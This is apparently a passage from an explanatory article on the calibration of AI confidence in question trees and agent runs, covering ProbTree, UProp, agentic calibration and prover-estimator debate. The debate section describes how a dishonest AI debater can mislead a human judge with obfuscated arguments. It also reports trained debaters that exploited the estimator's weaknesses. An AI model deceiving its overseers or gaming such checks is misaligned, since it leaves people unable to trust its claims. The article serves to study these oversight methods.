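A parent that needs several answers to be right might multiply their confidences. Lin and colleagues' first proposition is that this can fail even when every confidence is perfectly calibrated. In their example, an agent must succeed at two steps, and a single toss of a fair coin decides both. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is calibrated for each, and the product is 1/4. But the agent succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if the first succeeds on heads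 and the second on tails.

Their second proposition measures the size of the error. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In the coin example, the second term is 1/4 when ρ is 1 and −1/4 when ρ is −1, which gives the two true values. For a longer run, let pₖ be how often step k succeeds overall, and qₖ how often it succeeds when every earlier step has succeeded. The error in the product of the p's is at most the sum of the gaps |qₖ − pₖ| from the second step on. This bound uses true success rates, so any error in the agent's stated confidences is separate and additional.

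Multiplying the q's gives exactly the right answer. The 0.57 calculation was valid for the same reason, since the 0.95 is already conditional on the premise being true.

When answers share a premise, multiplying their confidences gives the wrong probability that all of them are usable. Suppose the parent needs three answers about the North Bridge's corrosion, and their shared premise has a 60% chance of being true. If the premise is true, each answer has a 95% chance of being usable, and their other errors are independent. The chance that all three are usable is 0.6 × 0.95³, or 51%, because the premise is true for all of them or for none. Multiplying the three reported confidences of 0.95 gives 86%, while multiplying the three overall chances of 57% gives 19%. Calculating the correct figure requires knowing that the answers share a premise, which is one reason to attach assumptions to answers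 as text.

### When siblings agree

The parent can make a worse mistake by treating the three answers as evidence that the bridge is corroded. Lin and colleagues describe how much weight votes should carry. If votes are independent given the truth, each multiplies the odds by its own factor, but any number of perfectly correlated votes count as a single vote.

Suppose the parent starts with 60% confidence in the corrosion, or odds of 1.5 to 1. It sends questions about it to three subcalls, each with separate evidence about the bridge. Each subcall always gives a direct answer if the premise is true, and a quarter of the time if it is false. Each direct answer then multiplies the odds by 4, so three raise them to 96 to 1, or 99%. If all three subcalls have the same document and always read it the same way, three direct answers multiply the odds by 4 only once, which gives 86%. If they have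 no evidence about the bridge, the parent should stay at 60%.

The parent gets three confident, consistent answers in each case, so it can't tell the cases apart without knowing what evidence each subcall had.

Lin and colleagues describe a method by Huang and colleagues for agents that discuss a question before voting. It estimates whether each agent would have voted differently without its neighbours' messages, and discounts the votes that would have changed. Sibling subcalls in a tree usually don't exchange messages, but a program could test them by removing the premise from the subquestion. If the program asks which bridge is rusting and the subcalls no longer name the North Bridge, their agreement came from the wording of the original subquestion.

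### Stated confidence in practice

Lin and colleagues also measured how well agents estimate their own chances of success. An agent running Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article, in at most six steps each. Agents running two smaller models did household tasks in a simulation called ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps. At each step, the agent gave the probability that it would succeed at the whole task. The researchers compared these estimates with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

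| Test and model | Tasks completed | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, step count | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, the differences between stated confidence and the step count were too uncertain to show which was better. On ALFWorld, the step count was clearly better on both measures, partly because failing runs tended to continue until they ran out of steps. The Llama agent's AUROC of 0.293 means it was usually more confident in the runs that failed. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 72% of the HotpotQA questions, and its confidence ranked runs better than the step count did. But its calibration error was 0.248,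 twice that of the Qwen agent.

The averages hide how the error in the agents' confidence changed during a run. On HotpotQA, the Qwen agent's confidence was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Lin and colleagues then adjusted all the confidences with a single correction curve, which reduced the overall error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at the late steps almost unchanged. All four agents were overconfident late in their runs.

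Calibration averaged over a whole tree could look good even when answers near the root are overconfident, because most subquestions are at the bottom. Developers would have to measure calibration separately at each level to detect this.

Multiplying stated confidences increased calibration error from 0.16 to 0.20 on single answers to 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains of four unrelated questions, mostly because the agent was overconfident about each answer. Dependence between steps mattered more on ALFWorld. After 20 steps, the product of the Qwen agent's actual per-step success rates was 49%, but 62% of runs had no failed step.

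The ALFWorld agents were also confident when they first went wrong. At the step with the first error, their stated confidence in the action averaged 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama, and only about 10% and 8% of those runs later succeeded. A rule that rechecked only low-confidence steps would have missed many of these errors. However, these were single agents making ordinary mistakes, with no false premises planted in their instructions.

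### Keeping the most confident answer

*Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes ProbTree, a system that uses confidence to choose the answer at each node of a question tree. A model splits the question into a tree, then works from the bottom up. At each node above the bottom, the model answers the question in three ways: from its subanswers, from retrieved documents, and from memory. The system keeps the answer with the highest confidence. Nodes at the bottom have no subanswers, so the system chooses between the other two.

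ProbTree measures confidence in an answer by the average log-probability of the words in the explanation that leads to it, rather than by asking the model to rate its confidence. This average reflects how probable that wording was under the model. An answer built from n subanswers gets the average of n + 2 scores: one for the way the model split the question, one for each subanswer, and one for the explanation that combines them.

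The team tested ProbTree with a version of GPT-3 on 500 questions from each of three collections. It scored 64.1, 41.5 and 71.8 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The best of the other methods run under the same conditions scored 60.2, 34.2 and 66.6. On HotpotQA, the first collection, ProbTree scored 62.6 without added results from Google. Removing the answers built from subanswers lowered the score by 6.7 points on each of the last two collections, but by only 0.2 on HotpotQA.

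One of Cao and colleagues' examples contains a false premise. The tree is meant to find which religious order founded Harvard College. The first subquestion returns "Massachusetts General Court", and the next is "Which religious order was Massachusetts General Court a part of?" The court was the colony's legislature and didn't belong to a religious order. The node above still returns "Puritan", the answer the root needs, so a tree can get a useful answer from a defective question.

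The same rule could easily keep a bad answer in the county's tree. An explanation of how road salt attacks steel is familiar text, so the model will assign its wording high probability. A reply that the documents mention no corrosion on the North Bridge departs from the question and may well score lower. If it does, ProbTree discards the reply that could have exposed the mistake before it reaches the parent.

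Averaging also hides a weak subanswer. Suppose a node with three subanswers has five scores. Four correspond to a probability of about 0.90 per word, and the fifth, for a doubtful subanswer, corresponds to 0.41. Averaging the log-probabilities gives the node about 0.77, nearly twice the doubtful subanswer's probability.

ProbTree has one advantage over a tree in which parents work only from subanswers. The county's root question doesn't assume that the North Bridge has corroded, so an answer drawn directly from the inspection report could be right. But the system would keep that answer only if it scored higher than the one based on the road salt subanswer.

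### Scoring the whole run

An agent's current step can look certain because of a doubtful choice it made earlier. *UProp*, by Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), divides the uncertainty at each step into two parts. The intrinsic part is how much the agent's decision varies when its earlier decisions stay fixed. The extrinsic part is the uncertainty the step inherits from those earlier decisions.

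Measuring the extrinsic part exactly would mean exploring every possible run, so UProp estimates it from a sample. By default, it samples ten runs, with ten alternative decisions at each step, and bases the estimate on how widely the alternatives differ. Averaged over five models, UProp's AUROC was 0.771 on tasks in a Linux operating system, compared with 0.748 for the best existing method. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Leaving out the extrinsic part lowered AUROC by 4.4 to 6.7 points on the operating-system tasks, depending on the model.

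UProp would help with a false premise only if the parent sometimes wrote a different one. If the parent wrote "South Bridge" in four of ten samples and "North Bridge" in six, UProp could carry that uncertainty into later steps. If the parent misread the report the same way every time, UProp would have no variation to measure. Duan and colleagues note that, in their method, an earlier decision with no variation adds no uncertainty to later steps.

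The method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) needs only one run of the task to estimate confidence. It calculates 48 features from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, such as how they changed between steps and how steady they were within a step. A simple statistical model, trained on past runs labelled as successes or failures, then estimates confidence from these features.

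This reduced calibration error from 0.454 for the agents' stated confidence to 0.102 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 0.656 to 0.031 on HLE, a still harder set. Separating successes from failures was more difficult. AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.706 on GPQA and from 0.614 to 0.644 on HLE. When most answers are wrong, a method can get a low calibration error largely by giving nearly every answer a low score.

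The trained model also has to suit the task. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on multiple-choice questions and applied it to HLE, the error was 0.504. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, a version trained on seven other collections had a lower calibration error than one trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but also a lower AUROC (0.647 against 0.686).

In a tree, a program could calculate this score from the subcall's full record and send the parent only the number. But if the subcall treated the North Bridge's corrosion as fact throughout, its record may look the same as that of a sound answer. Training might partly fix this if the labels counted an answer as a success only when its premise was also true, and if the features also covered the subquestion, including whether the parent had added details to it from memory.

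### Prover-estimator debate

Alignment researchers have also tried to design rules that use one AI system's probabilities to keep another honest. In a debate, two AI systems argue about a claim and a person judges the result. When the claim is complicated, one debater splits it into subclaims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a subclaim the person can judge directly.

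A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. Suppose it falsely claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. It splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows both debaters that a factor exists, but finding the range that contains it can take far more computing power than either has. The honest debater knows that one of the subclaims is false but can't tell which.

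*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) limits the second debater, the estimator, to assigning a probability to each subclaim that the prover splits from the main claim. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, bets that the probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. The prover wins the bet if the estimator's next set of probabilities, or the human judgement at the bottom of the tree, moves in the direction it predicted. If one of q subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each a 1/q chance of being false. The prover then can't find a probability that is badly wrong, so it gains very little.

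The protocol guarantees that an honest prover can earn at least a certain reward on nearly all questions if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its way of splitting the claim is stable. It also guarantees that, for any prover, some estimator limits the prover's average reward according to how often its answers are true. This second guarantee doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover can't win by choosing an unstable argument.

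Stability limits how much errors in the subclaims can affect the main claim. If each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer can be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. (This ρ is not the correlation used earlier.) A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10, because an error in any of them can make it wrong. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. That claim has a ρ of 4 however many studies there are. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) for a tree of depth d, so with a ρ of 3 and a depth of 3, it is 1/81 of a point. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the first version's definition of stability.

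The guarantee also assumes that the human judgement at the bottom is correct, and it holds on average over many questions rather than for each one. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and in the proof the amount grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The protocol also rejects some correct arguments because the prover can't find a stable version of them. Some alignment researchers admired the proof but thought it should change few minds about whether hidden flaws are a problem for recursive decomposition in general.

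Debates help with false premises because their subclaims are statements rather than questions. "Road salt caused the corrosion that the 2021 inspection found on the North Bridge" is false if the inspection found no such corrosion, so the estimator's probability for it should already account for the premise, which makes it 0.57. But the protocol can correct a wrong estimate only if the person at the bottom has the inspection report. Someone who sees only the sentence about salt might well accept it, and the protocol would treat the county's mistake as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic errors in human judgement as a problem for future protocols.

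An early attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator to answer multiple-choice questions about long passages, with larger models in place of the human judge. The debaters did not learn to reason truthfully, and either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and how training changes a model. Their experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that the model was too small, since the untrained estimator sometimes didn't return a valid probability.

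### Using confidence to decide what to check

Confidence scores can be useful even when they are inaccurate, because a parent that can't check all its subanswers needs only a rough ranking to choose which to check. Suppose a tree has 39 subanswers, about a tenth of them are wrong, and there is time to check ten. Checking ten at random would find 26% of the wrong ones on average. The next table estimates how many the parent would find by checking the ten with the lowest confidence, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

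| AUROC of the confidence scores | Wrong subanswers found with ten checks |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 16% |
| 0.50 | 26% |
| 0.63 | 41% |
| 0.77 | 60% |

The last two rows use UProp's average scores on StrategyQA and on the operating-system tasks. Even with the weaker score, UProp finds about one and a half times as many errors as random checking. UProp also did slightly better than the other methods when used to decide which StrategyQA answers to reject.

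The first row shows the risk with false premises. If subcalls are more confident about the North Bridge's corrosion than about most sound questions, checking the least confident answers first is worse than choosing at random. Using a few of the ten checks on randomly chosen subanswers would limit the loss and provide data on how often confident answers have false premises.

Lin and colleagues argue that the decision to step in should depend on how much intervening now would improve the expected result compared with letting the agent continue, not just on the risk of failure. Opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person may be equally likely, but only the first is easy to undo. In a tree, the parent should also consider how likely a wrong subanswer is to change its own result.

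Suppose the county's parent can make only one lookup. A wrong answer about traffic would change its recommendation 90% of the time, and the traffic answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, so the risk from it is 18%. A wrong answer about road salt would change the recommendation 60% of the time. If the parent accepts the subcall's confidence of 0.95, it puts the risk from the road salt answer at 3% and checks the traffic figures. If it also includes the premise probability, the road salt answer has a 43% chance of being wrong and the risk is 0.43 × 0.6, or about 26%, so it should open the inspection report instead.
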